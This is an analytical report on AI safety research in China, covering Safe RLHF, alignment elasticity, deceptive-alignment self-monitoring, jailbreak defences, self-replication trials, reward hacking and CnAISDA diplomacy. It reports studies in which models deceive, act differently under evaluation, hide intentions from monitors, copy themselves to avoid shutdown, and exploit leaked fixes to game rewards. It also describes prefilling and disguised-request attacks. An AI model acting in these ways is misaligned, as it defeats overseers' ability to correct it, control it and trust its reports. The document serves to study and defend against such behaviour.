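Other researchers have mostly worked on the mathematics of Safe RLHF. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), the method lacks a formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers two algorithms with proofs that they converge on the best solution. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*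 (November 2026) introduces a stricter version in which every model run during training must stay within the limits, including those used only to collect feedback. These proofs take people's judgements of harm as given, so they don't solve the problem of annotators who can't recognise harm.

### The data behind the method

The training data came from a companion project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which published 333,963 safety labels for answers to provocative questions, and 361,903 comparisons between answers for each of the two qualities. Several annotators labelled each answer, so the dataset contains only 99,734 different question-answer pairs, based on 16,851 questions. Many of those questions came from a collection that Anthropic had published.

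Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, theft, privacy violations, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse. One category covers drugs, weapons and banned substances, and another is "Controversial Topics, Politics". An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category.

The annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the harmlessness rankings are very noisy. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data. This matters most for categories like politics, where people in different countries disagree about what counts as harm.

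The group released the data and code for Safe RLHF, which makes the research easy to check and build on. But the data licence forbids commercial use, so a company that wanted to train a product with the method would need its own data or permission.

### Why models return to their old behaviour

Safe RLHF adjusts a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that such adjustments are shallow. They described models as "elastic", meaning that models resist moving away from their pretrained behaviour and return to it quickly when trained in the opposite direction. The group presented the paper in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

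The theoretical argument treats a language model as a compression program. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, a computer needs one bit to store that word, and if the probability is 1/8, it needs three. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well, and training it amounts to improving its compression of the training data.

A model has limited capacity, so it cannot compress everything perfectly. Compressing a huge dataset slightly worse wastes more space in total than compressing a tiny one much worse. When new data disturb the model, it therefore keeps total compression highest by fitting the small dataset less well. Under the assumptions of Ji and colleagues' theorem, the change in how well the model fits each dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring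 stretches further.

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao et al., 2023) describes a model that a Chinese company pretrained on 2.6 trillion tokens and then taught to answer questions with a little over 100,000 examples. If each example had 1,000 tokens, the pretraining data would be about 26,000 times as large as the set of examples. According to the theorem, a small amount of further training would then disturb what the model learned from the examples roughly 26,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

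That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model that learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The theory explains why alignment might be fragile, but the experiments are better evidence that it is fragile.

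In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, which moves a model forwards, and later copies on answers from earlier ones, which moves it back. Moving back produced a lower training loss, meaning a better fit, in all 27 comparisons. The difference varied a lot. In one comparison the losses were 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards, and in another they were 0.2320 and 0.2327. An earlier copy's answers may be more predictable, which would lower the loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier state.

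The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews to check that the effect was not specific to safety. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster. The decline slowed after a small number of unsafe examples, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model settling near its pretrained behaviour.

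The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers tested this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and with versions of another small model trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. If the pattern continues, the best current models would lose their safety training even more easily, but this is a long extrapolation because the leading open-weight models are now far larger than 7 billion parameters.

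This helps explain why the safeguards in open-weight models are so easy to remove. Ji and colleagues warn that better methods for reversing alignment would make removing them much cheaper. They mention cleaning the pretraining data as an effective but expensive alternative, in line with the 2026 guidance from Concordia AI and Zhipu staff. The result also counts against the group's own earlier method, Safe RLHF, because it relies on training after pretraining.

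The argument applies to anything the later training teaches. If the developer added both after pretraining, refusals to discuss Chinese politics should be about as easy to remove from downloaded weights as refusals to help with a cyberattack.

### Teaching a model to check its own reasoning

Safe RLHF evaluates only a model's answers. A model could give harmless answers during training while pursuing a different goal, a problem known as *deceptive alignment*. Developers can look for signs of deception in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. If developers use a second model to penalise deceptive reasoning, the first model may learn to leave out its real reasons.

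In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model check its own reasoning. They collected reasoning from an existing model, mostly about the harmful questions in BeaverTails. GPT-4o then wrote a comment on each piece of reasoning, rating its risk and explaining the rating, and human annotators corrected the comments. The researchers then trained two small models to produce reasoning, a comment on that reasoning and a safer answer, in that order.

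The group wrote DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios, to measure deception. The scenarios cover flattering the user, breaking rules to reach a goal, dodging honest answers, behaving well only under observation, and deliberately underperforming. Testers first ask a neutral question to learn the model's normal preference, then pressure it to act differently. The model counts as deceptive if its reasoning still matches its original preference but its answer does not. All 26 models tested showed some deception.

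| Model version | Deception rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Deception rate, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning before it answers | 37.4% | 27.2% |
| Version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| The same version with STAR-1, an existing safety method | 22.2% | 20.7% |
| Self-monitoring | 20.6% | 15.6% |

Ji and colleagues report an average reduction of 43.8% with self-monitoring compared with the original models. Its advantage over the existing safety method is much smaller, at about three of the 180 scenarios (1.6 percentage points) for Llama and about nine for Qwen. GPT-4o judged the results, and its mistakes could easily account for differences this small.

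The result is stronger for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as an agreement to help, and lets the model continue. These attacks worked about 80% of the time against the original models and 5% of the time against the self-monitoring ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers took Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had been trained to be harmless, and rewarded it only for being helpful, to create a conflict between the two goals. Its instructions described some conversations as evaluation before release and others as real use. When a monitor checked only the answers, deceptive reasoning became more common, and the gap between the model's behaviour in the two situations grew. When a larger outside model also penalised deceptive reasoning, that reasoning became rarer but the gap still grew, which suggests that the model had learned to hide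 its intentions.

With self-monitoring, there was less deceptive reasoning and the gap was smaller. The training used the same mathematics as Safe RLHF, with λ setting the penalty for failing the self-check. To stop the model from simply rating itself favorably, the researchers kept the checker separate and updated it only every 15 steps.

This result is useful because it reproduces a known danger of monitoring and then reduces it. However, the method assumes that the model is already aligned enough to diagnose itself, a weakness that Ji and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model that deceives its developers in its answers might also deceive them in its self-check. The experiment used a fairly small model and ran for only 150 steps, which is too short to show whether the model would eventually learn to fool the checker.

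### Deception without intention

*AI Deception* defines deception by its effects, which avoids the common objection that a language model can't deceive anyone because it has no intentions. A model's message is deceptive if it leads someone to a belief that differs from the model's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the model. For example, an agent deceives a user if it reports that a program passed its tests when it knows the program failed them, the user approves the work as a result, and the agent's training rewards approval. An honest mistake is different because the model gains nothing from it.

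The definition makes deception easier to study, but testers still have to establish what a model "believes" and what benefits it. DeceptionBench does this with its neutral question, a rough substitute because a model may answer differently just because the question is different.

The survey attributes deception to a combination of an incentive from training, the ability to plan and carry it out, and a trigger such as weak supervision. Developers can act on each of these by rewarding honest reasoning as well as good results, restricting an agent's access to tools, and testing it under pressure. The survey also warns that countermeasures may favour models that deceive more skilfully, as happened with the outside monitor in the Gemma experiment.

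Some of its claims are too strong. The claim that developers cannot remove deception from advanced models without damaging their intelligence is better read as a conjecture. The group's own self-monitoring work reported less deception with no loss of task accuracy, but that experiment doesn't disprove the claim because it used small models and did not eliminate deception.

The survey's policy recommendations include independent audits, controls built into hardware, and reports that outsiders can verify. Employees of Alibaba and Tencent contributed to the survey, but the AIIA commitments that both companies signed require none of these measures.

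### Regulators, content control and company use

Chinese regulators don't test for deception, deliberate underperformance or the reversal of alignment. The group published on them in 2024 and 2025, before the regulator's warnings of September 2026, so compliance is an unlikely motive. International reputation is more plausible, since the papers are in English and the survey thanks two prominent Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, for their comments. But reputation doesn't fully explain the choice of subject, because academics can win recognition abroad with easier ones. The work is good evidence that these researchers take the risks seriously. It is much weaker evidence that companies do, because a university doesn't risk losing customers by publishing such papers.

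Safe RLHF is also well suited to content control. Its cost model learns whatever annotators call harmful, so a company could train one on the regulator's list of forbidden content without changing the mathematics. A chatbot can fail the official test either by answering forbidden questions or by refusing too many harmless ones, so a method that maximises helpfulness while limiting harm is a natural way to meet both requirements. This doesn't mean that the group designed it for censorship. Anthropic and OpenAI had already used related methods to make their models less harmful, and a method for limiting one kind of output will usually work for another.

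The clearest case of a company using the group's work is Baichuan 2, which the start-up Baichuan released in 2023. Seven members of the Peking University group, including Yaodong Yang, co-wrote its technical report. Baichuan modelled its safety test, which has 70,000 questions in seven categories, on BeaverTails. In the "sensitive topics" category, the larger Baichuan chat model scored 87.1% and Meta's comparable Llama 2 model scored 53.4%. In the other six, the two models were within about one percentage point of each other.

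Baichuan's advantage therefore came almost entirely from sensitive topics. In the report, this category covers racial hatred, international politics, legal loopholes and relations between people and AI, so the result is not simply a measure of censorship. The sample questions include whether the model supports hegemonism, which is a political term in China, and whether humans or AI are smarter.

The Baichuan 2 report also shows that the company did not adopt the central idea of Safe RLHF and instead trained the model with one reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Perhaps a single model was cheaper or easier to fit into its existing system. Even with Yang's group on the project, the company adopted the approach to testing more readily than the training method.

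Baichuan isn't one of the eight main developers, and none of those eight is publicly known to train its models with Safe RLHF or self-monitoring. They could be using either method without saying so, because the code for Safe RLHF is public and companies rarely describe their safety training in detail. A developer could easily show that it at least tests for the problems the group studies by publishing a new model's score on DeceptionBench.

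## Research at Tsinghua, Fudan and the Shanghai and Beijing institutes

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University is part of a fast-growing field. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups in July 2026, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Tsinghua and Fudan have two of the best-known university programmes. Outside the universities, the main centres are Shanghai AI Laboratory and a smaller Beijing institute led by the scientist Yi Zeng.

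### Tsinghua: from test questions to safety reasoning

Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua wrote some of the first safety tests for Chinese chatbots. In April 2023, shortly after Baidu launched its first public chatbot, the group published a test covering eight kinds of harm, such as insults, crime and "sensitive topics", and six ways of tricking a model into harmful answers. *SafetyBench* followed in September with 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. A computer can mark such a test easily, but a model that recognises the safe option may still help a user who asks for something dangerous.

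The group's later tools better reflect how people use the models. ShieldLM (2024) checks another model's answers against rules the developer can change, and explains its verdict. *Agent-SafetyBench* (December 2024) puts agents in 349 simulated environments, such as an email account or a web shop, and gives them 2,000 tasks. None of the 16 agents scored above 60%. In 2026, CAICT reached a similar conclusion about agents.

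Another Tsinghua group, led by Jun Zhu, studies why a model that refuses a direct request will often comply when the same request is disguised. Standard safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse questions that look harmful, but a harmful question placed inside a story or a piece of code no longer looks like the training examples. *STAIR* (2025), by researchers from Zhu's group and elsewhere, describes a way to train a model to work out what a request involves before answering it.

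The first step teaches the model a format through worked examples that begin with an analysis of the question and a plan, continue with step-by-step reasoning, and end with a short answer. The model's instructions are to "pivot immediately to a safety-focused reasoning process" if a risk comes up. For example, if a user asks for a scene in which a retired chemist teaches a grandchild to make a nerve agent, with exact quantities, a model that works through the request should notice that the quantities would be just as useful outside the story.

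In the second step, the model practises. It tries several possible next steps for each question, follows each to a final answer, and rates the answers for safety (*S*) and helpfulness (*H*), both on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers combine the two ratings in one formula:

R = S·H + 2S

| Answer | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe but useless, such as a bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
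| Harmful but too vague to use | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Because R equals S(H + 2) and H + 2 is always positive, every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers the score of an unsafe one. Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee this ranking because it limits only average harm.

The search then scores each earlier step by averaging the final scores of its continuations. A step whose four continuations score 3, 3, 1 and −1 gets 1.5, and one whose continuations score 1, −1, −3 and −3 gets −1.5. Over several rounds, training makes the model more likely to take the first step and less likely to take the second. The model therefore gets feedback on where its reasoning went wrong, which a single score for the final answer would not provide. The researchers also train a separate model to score steps, which can guide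 a search for better answers when people use the chatbot.

On StrongREJECT, a test that uses harmful requests and common jailbreaks, the method raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from about 0.4 to 0.88 out of 1. Adding the search raised the score to 0.94, close to that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The model also kept more of its helpfulness than models trained simply to refuse.

These are large gains for a model with 8 billion parameters. But the model rates its own answers during training, so it can't learn to avoid a danger it doesn't detect. This matters more for biology than for insults, because in biology a harmless-looking detail may be the dangerous one. The known jailbreaks in the test are also easier to resist than attacks designed against this particular model.

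Some of the same researchers then applied the idea to DeepSeek's R1. For RealSafe-R1, published in April 2025, they had R1 write 15,000 examples of reasoning that ended in a suitable refusal or answer, and trained smaller versions of R1 on them. The models became much harder to misuse and kept their reasoning ability. DeepSeek could have done this at very little cost. A year later, FAR.AI still got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro almost every time. Either DeepSeek had not used such a method, or it failed against determined attackers on a much larger model.

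### Fudan: can a model copy itself?

The best-known Chinese work on loss of control comes from Xudong Pan, Min Yang and colleagues at Fudan University. They found that two AI models could already replicate themselves, and published the result in December 2024 as *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. OpenAI and Google had tested their own, stronger models for self-replication and reported the lowest level of risk.

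The researchers tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They connected each one to software that let it plan, run commands on its computer and read the results, then told it to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success only if a second copy was running separately from the first and could respond. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten.

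With only ten trials, Llama's result is consistent with any true success rate between about 19% and 81%, and Qwen's with any rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, by the usual 95% standard. The claim that such models can sometimes copy themselves is well supported, since one clear success is enough to prove it, but the evidence that Qwen is better at it than Llama is weaker.

Pan and colleagues also described two more worrying scenarios. In one, an agent replicated itself to avoid a shutdown, and in the other, a copy made further copies. If each copy makes one more every round and all keep running, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. The fear of an "uncontrolled population of AIs" is based on this kind of growth, which assumes there are enough available computers to run every copy.

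The main objection to the study concerns this assumption. The weights were already on the machine, the agent had permission to use them, and there was enough hardware for a second copy. Copying files and starting a program under those conditions is an ordinary task for a system administrator. A model loose on the internet would face problems that the Fudan trials didn't test. It would have to find or pay for powerful computers, move a very large file without anyone noticing, and keep running after the machine's owner investigated the electricity use.

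The Fudan group replied partly by pointing to how the models handled missing files and conflicting software. The models stopped other programs, restarted the system or searched the machine for information, without being told how. The researchers regard the ability as an early signal, which necessarily comes before the disaster. They also said that they had followed OpenAI's and Google's own methods, so an objection to the test also applies to those companies' reassuring results.

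A second study, in March 2025, went further towards answering the objection. The group tested 32 AI systems over hundreds of trials, and 11 of them replicated themselves. One of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. More capable models were generally better at replicating. In some trials, a system copied itself to another machine without being explicitly told to, or adapted to a machine that lacked the necessary software or hardware.

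The objection still has some force because the researchers also set up these harsher conditions. In *RepliBench* (April 2025), Britain's AI Security Institute instead divided replication in the wild into four abilities: getting money and computing power, stealing weights, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent a server and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up a lasting deployment. The institute concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat. By December 2025, it reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%.

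One of the four abilities, obtaining the weights, hardly matters for an open-weight model because anyone can download them. This makes self-replication easier for the kind of model that most Chinese developers release. But a criminal who wants a thousand copies of Qwen can already make them, so the added danger comes from copies that nobody wants and nobody is monitoring.

The first Fudan trials told the model what to do, so they didn't show whether it would copy itself without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory that AI Safety in China reported on, tried to quantify that risk. The researchers gave agents realistic jobs, such as keeping a busy online service running, and measured whether they made more copies of themselves than the job needed. More than half of the 21 models exceeded the researchers' risk limit when under pressure.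 This isn't evidence of a wish to survive, since an agent that starts too many copies may just be bad at estimating demand. The extra copies could still leave an operator with more running agents than anyone had approved.

The Fudan studies are some of the better evidence that some Chinese researchers take frontier risk seriously. No Chinese regulator had asked about self-replication in December 2024, and the group published an alarming result about a model from one of the country's largest companies. But striking claims also attract attention, and ten trials on a prepared machine could not support a phrase as strong as "surpassed the red line".

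### Shanghai: training safety and capability together

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to show that a developer doesn't have to choose between safety and capability. According to its "AI-45° Law", the two should rise together. *R²AI* (2025) adds that a model can be too far above the 45° line, where extra safety "may unnecessarily stall innovation". In July 2025, the laboratory presented *SafeWork-R1* (2025) as a demonstration. The model reads text and images and reasons before it answers. The laboratory built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

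Training had four stages:

1. The model learns from examples to reason at length.
2. It practises on questions about safety, values, knowledge and general ability, with a reward that combines helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. It learns to keep its reasoning short, because the laboratory found that a model that overthinks is also less safe.
4. It learns to search outside sources and to compare what it finds with what it already knows, so that it neither trusts every web page nor invents an answer.

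In one of the laboratory's examples, which shows what the training is for, a user asks for help with balance and control while snowboarding and attaches a photo of a stunt in a city street. The question is harmless by itself, and a filter for forbidden words would not flag it. SafeWork-R1 answers it and then warns that urban snowboarding is risky, that the area should be safe and legal, and that the rider needs protective gear.

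The rewards in the second stage come largely from *verifiers*, separate models that judge the answers. To train the safety verifier, the laboratory generated 45,000 examples, mostly with images, and added 20,000 ordinary questions so it wouldn't treat everything as dangerous. Human annotators sorted answers into six classes, which distinguish justified refusals from unnecessary ones. A second verifier judges values. The laboratory consulted experts in the humanities and social sciences on its categories, had GPT-4o write scenarios in which values conflict, and kept 80,000 of 140,000 examples. An answer to a malicious question counts as good only if it also steers the conversation towards something constructive.

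SafeWork-R1 improved on its base model by an average of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on seven general tests.

| Safety test | What it covers | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests that use images | 92.0% |
| MSSBench | Requests whose safety depends on the situation in the image | 74.8% |
| SIUO | Harmless text and image that are dangerous in combination | 90.5% |
| FLAMES | Harmlessness and values, in Chinese | 65.3% |

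The four scores average about 81%. If the laboratory calculated the improvement from averages, the base model would have scored about 55%. SafeWork-R1 also outscored Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 on these tests. The laboratory repeated the training on three other models, including a 70-billion-parameter one derived from DeepSeek's R1, and reports that safety and capability rose together in those models too.

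This is good evidence that safety training need not make a model worse at other things, but weaker evidence that it makes a model more capable. The first stage teaches the base model to reason at length, which it didn't do before, and this would probably raise its scores in mathematics and science even without safety training. A better comparison would be with a copy of the model that went through the same stages without the safety rewards.

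The laboratory also designed the risk categories in its training data to be consistent with the tests, so it trained the model on the kinds of question the tests contained. The safety verifier was right about 86% of the time on the laboratory's own test set, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. The verifier's error rate, about one judgement in seven, was similar to that of Peking University's cost model.

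In SafeWork-R1, "safety" includes value alignment and trustworthiness. None of the four tests mainly measures whether a model would help with a biological weapon or escape human control. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote FLAMES itself, and *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that FLAMES checks for "Chinese values, such as harmony" as well as ordinary harmlessness. A rise of almost half in "safety" is therefore little evidence about the risks in the laboratory's own framework, which it published in the same month.

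### Beijing: too many tests to trust one judge

Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2024. It is separate from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which mostly works on making AI more capable.

The institute's most useful work for other researchers is probably *PandaGuard* (May 2025), a system for testing jailbreaks. Jailbreak studies usually try a few attacks on a few models, and their results are hard to compare. PandaGuard has separate components for the attacker, the defender and the judge, so researchers can replace any one of them while keeping the others the same. It includes 19 attacks and 12 defences, and the researchers used it to test 49 models.

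No defence was best in every respect. A filter that stops more attacks may also block more harmless questions or cost more to run. The choice of judge also changed the results noticeably, since two judges can classify the same answer differently, one as a successful attack and the other as a harmless generality. This affects much of the research on Chinese models, because a small gain measured with one judge may disappear with another. Peking University's self-monitoring study, for example, relied on GPT-4o alone.

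In February 2026, the institute followed with *ForesightSafety Bench*, which covers frontier risks more directly. It begins with seven basic areas of safety and adds robots, AI for science, social and environmental risks, catastrophic and existential risks, and eight industries, for a total of 94 kinds of risk. The researchers tested more than 20 leading models. This range helps developers find weaknesses they hadn't thought of, but a single overall score would be almost useless, because good results on dozens of everyday risks could hide a bad one on loss of control.

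The institute has since turned to the security of agents. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, led several Chinese government bodies to issue warnings and start work on standards in early 2026. It also covered agent security tools from the Beijing institute and from Tsinghua researchers working with Ant Group. Agents can delete files or leak passwords, so companies and officials already wanted such tools, and researchers had a practical reason to build them whatever they thought about more distant risks.

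### What Concordia AI counts

The number of Chinese papers on frontier safety has risen almost tenfold in about three years.

| Period | Papers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 on average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | EconoTimes, from Concordia AI's 2026 report |
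| April 2026 | 57 | EconoTimes, from Concordia AI's 2026 report |

The last two figures are for single months, which can be unusually high or low because of conference deadlines, but the trend is clear. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten, which would be five or six of the April 2026 papers.

In its 2024 edition, Concordia AI counted both published papers and preprints. A paper needed a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and had to concern large models or AI for scientific research. This excluded many safety papers on smaller models, as well as work on military AI and the protection of model weights. The count is therefore narrower than "AI safety" in everyday Chinese use, where *anquan* would include that security work.

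The count still covers a broad range of topics. Alignment was the most common, and the others were robustness against attacks, tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) and "systemic safety", which ranges from chemical weapons to watermarks and deepfake detection. A paper on marking AI-generated text counts as much as one on whether a model resists shutdown, although Chinese regulators already care about the first problem. Interpretability made up a much smaller share, partly because much interpretability research uses models too small to be included.

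To find the main groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior researchers. It required three papers per senior researcher, which shortened the list from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, even though output was rising.

Some groups on the 2024 list were Chinese only in a loose sense. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and the safety researchers on ByteDance's Responsible AI team were based in the United States. Their papers are some evidence about Chinese talent and Chinese companies, but weaker evidence about what research institutions in China choose to support.

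The number of groups grew from 24 at the end of 2024 to 28 in July 2026, much more slowly than the number of papers. If Concordia AI kept the same rule, most of the extra papers came from groups already on the list or from researchers who publish too rarely to qualify.

Comparisons with other countries are rare. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that about 40% of the AI safety papers published between 2017 and 2022 had American authors and about 12% had Chinese ones. Its definition of safety differs from Concordia AI's, and its figures predate the recent growth, so they show only that China started well behind. To see whether China has caught up, someone would have to apply the same rules to both countries' papers from 2026.

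### Who pays for the research

Most of the funding for this research probably comes from the state, because most of the groups are at public universities and state-backed institutes. These institutions pay for salaries and computers from general budgets, and no published figure shows how much goes to frontier safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that by spring 2024 Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding levels for safety research, which suggests that some considered the existing amount too low.

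Private donations are even harder to trace. EconoTimes cites an estimate by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the research firm Yishan Data that Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in money and goods in 2023, about 77% of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but this figure covers every science and doesn't show the share for AI safety, which could be close to zero.

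In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". In the United States and Britain, a few wealthy foundations pay for much of the safety research done outside companies and universities. Those foundations can't easily do the same in China. A foreign non-profit has to register an office there or work through a Chinese partner and send the funds to the partner's bank account. Since 2023, China's charity law has said that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

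Safety researchers in China have few places to work. A university offers security and some freedom, but rewards publications. A company that sells safety tests has to work on what customers will buy, which is often help with passing the regulator's tests. Independent groups are best placed to publish a result that embarrasses both a ministry and a large company, but China has few of them.

The lack of money also makes the existing research somewhat better evidence that the researchers believe safety matters. A graduate student who chose frontier safety in 2023, when the field had few grants or jobs, gave up better-paid work on making models more capable. The argument is weaker for those who joined later, when safety had become respectable and a good way to get a paper into an international conference.

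### From papers to products

Paper counts can rise for reasons unrelated to concern about AI. Chinese universities, like those elsewhere, reward researchers for publishing, and a jailbreak study needs little more than access to a model and a list of dangerous questions. The total number of AI papers has also grown very fast, so nobody can tell from a count of safety papers alone whether Chinese researchers now spend a larger share of their effort on safety.

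No major Chinese developer is publicly known to have adopted the methods from STAIR, RealSafe-R1 or SafeWork-R1, although this is partly because developers publish so little. All three improved models that companies had already released. SafeWork-R1 started from one of Alibaba's models, so Alibaba could have compared the two and adopted whatever worked.

Companies also seem to have few people who could put the research to use. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimated that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. That would be 40 to 80 people across eight developers, at a time when Chinese researchers were publishing 57 papers in a month. They run a safety training community whose students often work at these companies, so they are in a position to know. But they are also looking for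 donors and want to place their own staff inside the companies, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage. The estimate presumably leaves out the much larger number of people who work on content safety.

A known problem can persist in the practice tasks used to train AI agents. Developers often buy these tasks from outside suppliers, and they reward agents for success. In two-thirds of the practice environments that the phone maker Xiaomi published for its MiMo model, the record of past changes to the code leaked information. An agent that was supposed to repair a program could look up the repair in that record, get the reward and learn that cheating works, a habit known as *reward hacking*. Irregular's tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 showed much the same habit.

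Fixing reward hacking requires someone to check thousands of tasks, not a scientific breakthrough. CMLKevin and Sun report from conversations with employees that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and consider delays too expensive. But reward hacking also makes models worse at their jobs, so even a company with no interest in safety has a reason to address it. DeepSeek appears to be doing so, since AI Safety in China announced an item on its methods in October 2026. Chinese research has probably had the best chance of reaching products when it solves problems like this one. There is little sign so far that developers have used the universities' findings on self-replication or hidden deception, where a fix would bring a company few customers.

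## Safety work as international diplomacy

Safety research that earns developers little can still help the Chinese government in its dealings with other countries. Since 2025, AI safety has given the government a place at a foreign summit, a theme for its own annual conference and a subject for talks with the United States.

### A network launched in Paris

Chinese scholars presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. The Carnegie Endowment paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concludes that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions.

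The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests alongside the safety experts.

Britain's institute is part of the government. It started with £50 million a year, has over 100 full-time staff and tests models itself. CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own in June 2025, and Elmgren and colleagues found no change that October. Its phone number and address are Tsinghua's. Some of its members test models, but they did so before joining, and membership gives them no right to see a model before its release. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo found little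 public evidence that even Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand such access from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

CnAISDA's network structure alone is weak evidence that it is for show, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. France and India didn't mention loss of control when they launched theirs, whereas CnAISDA's launch text warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

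CnAISDA's founders adjusted their wording for foreign readers. The English name puts safety before development, and the Chinese name reverses the order. The English and Chinese versions of the launch text differ in similar ways. The English version welcomes countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", and the Chinese one adds development. The English version proposes warning thresholds for the most dangerous systems, while the Chinese one proposes only early warning (预警). But the Chinese text also mentions catastrophic and existential risks and calls for agreement on red lines, so the founders didn't reserve these subjects for foreign readers.

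CnAISDA's largest known activity since then was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, the conference's first main session to focus on safety. There, Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed that the government supported CnAISDA. According to Concordia AI, no official had said so publicly before. CnAISDA also put its name on the follow-up text about company commitments and hosted panels on subjects such as how countries could verify an agreement on AI. It took part in the 2026 conference too, and needed no laboratory or legal powers for any of this work.

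### The scholars who built it

Four people feature in the Carnegie account. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 WAIC, he said of future AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote a *Science* article warning of an irreversible loss of human control. Yi Zeng, the head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, became CnAISDA's main public voice.

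Singer and colleagues trace concern about catastrophic risks among Chinese technical experts back to the late 2010s. In November 2023, Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes. The Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting on economic and social policy, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and a network spared the government from choosing between them.

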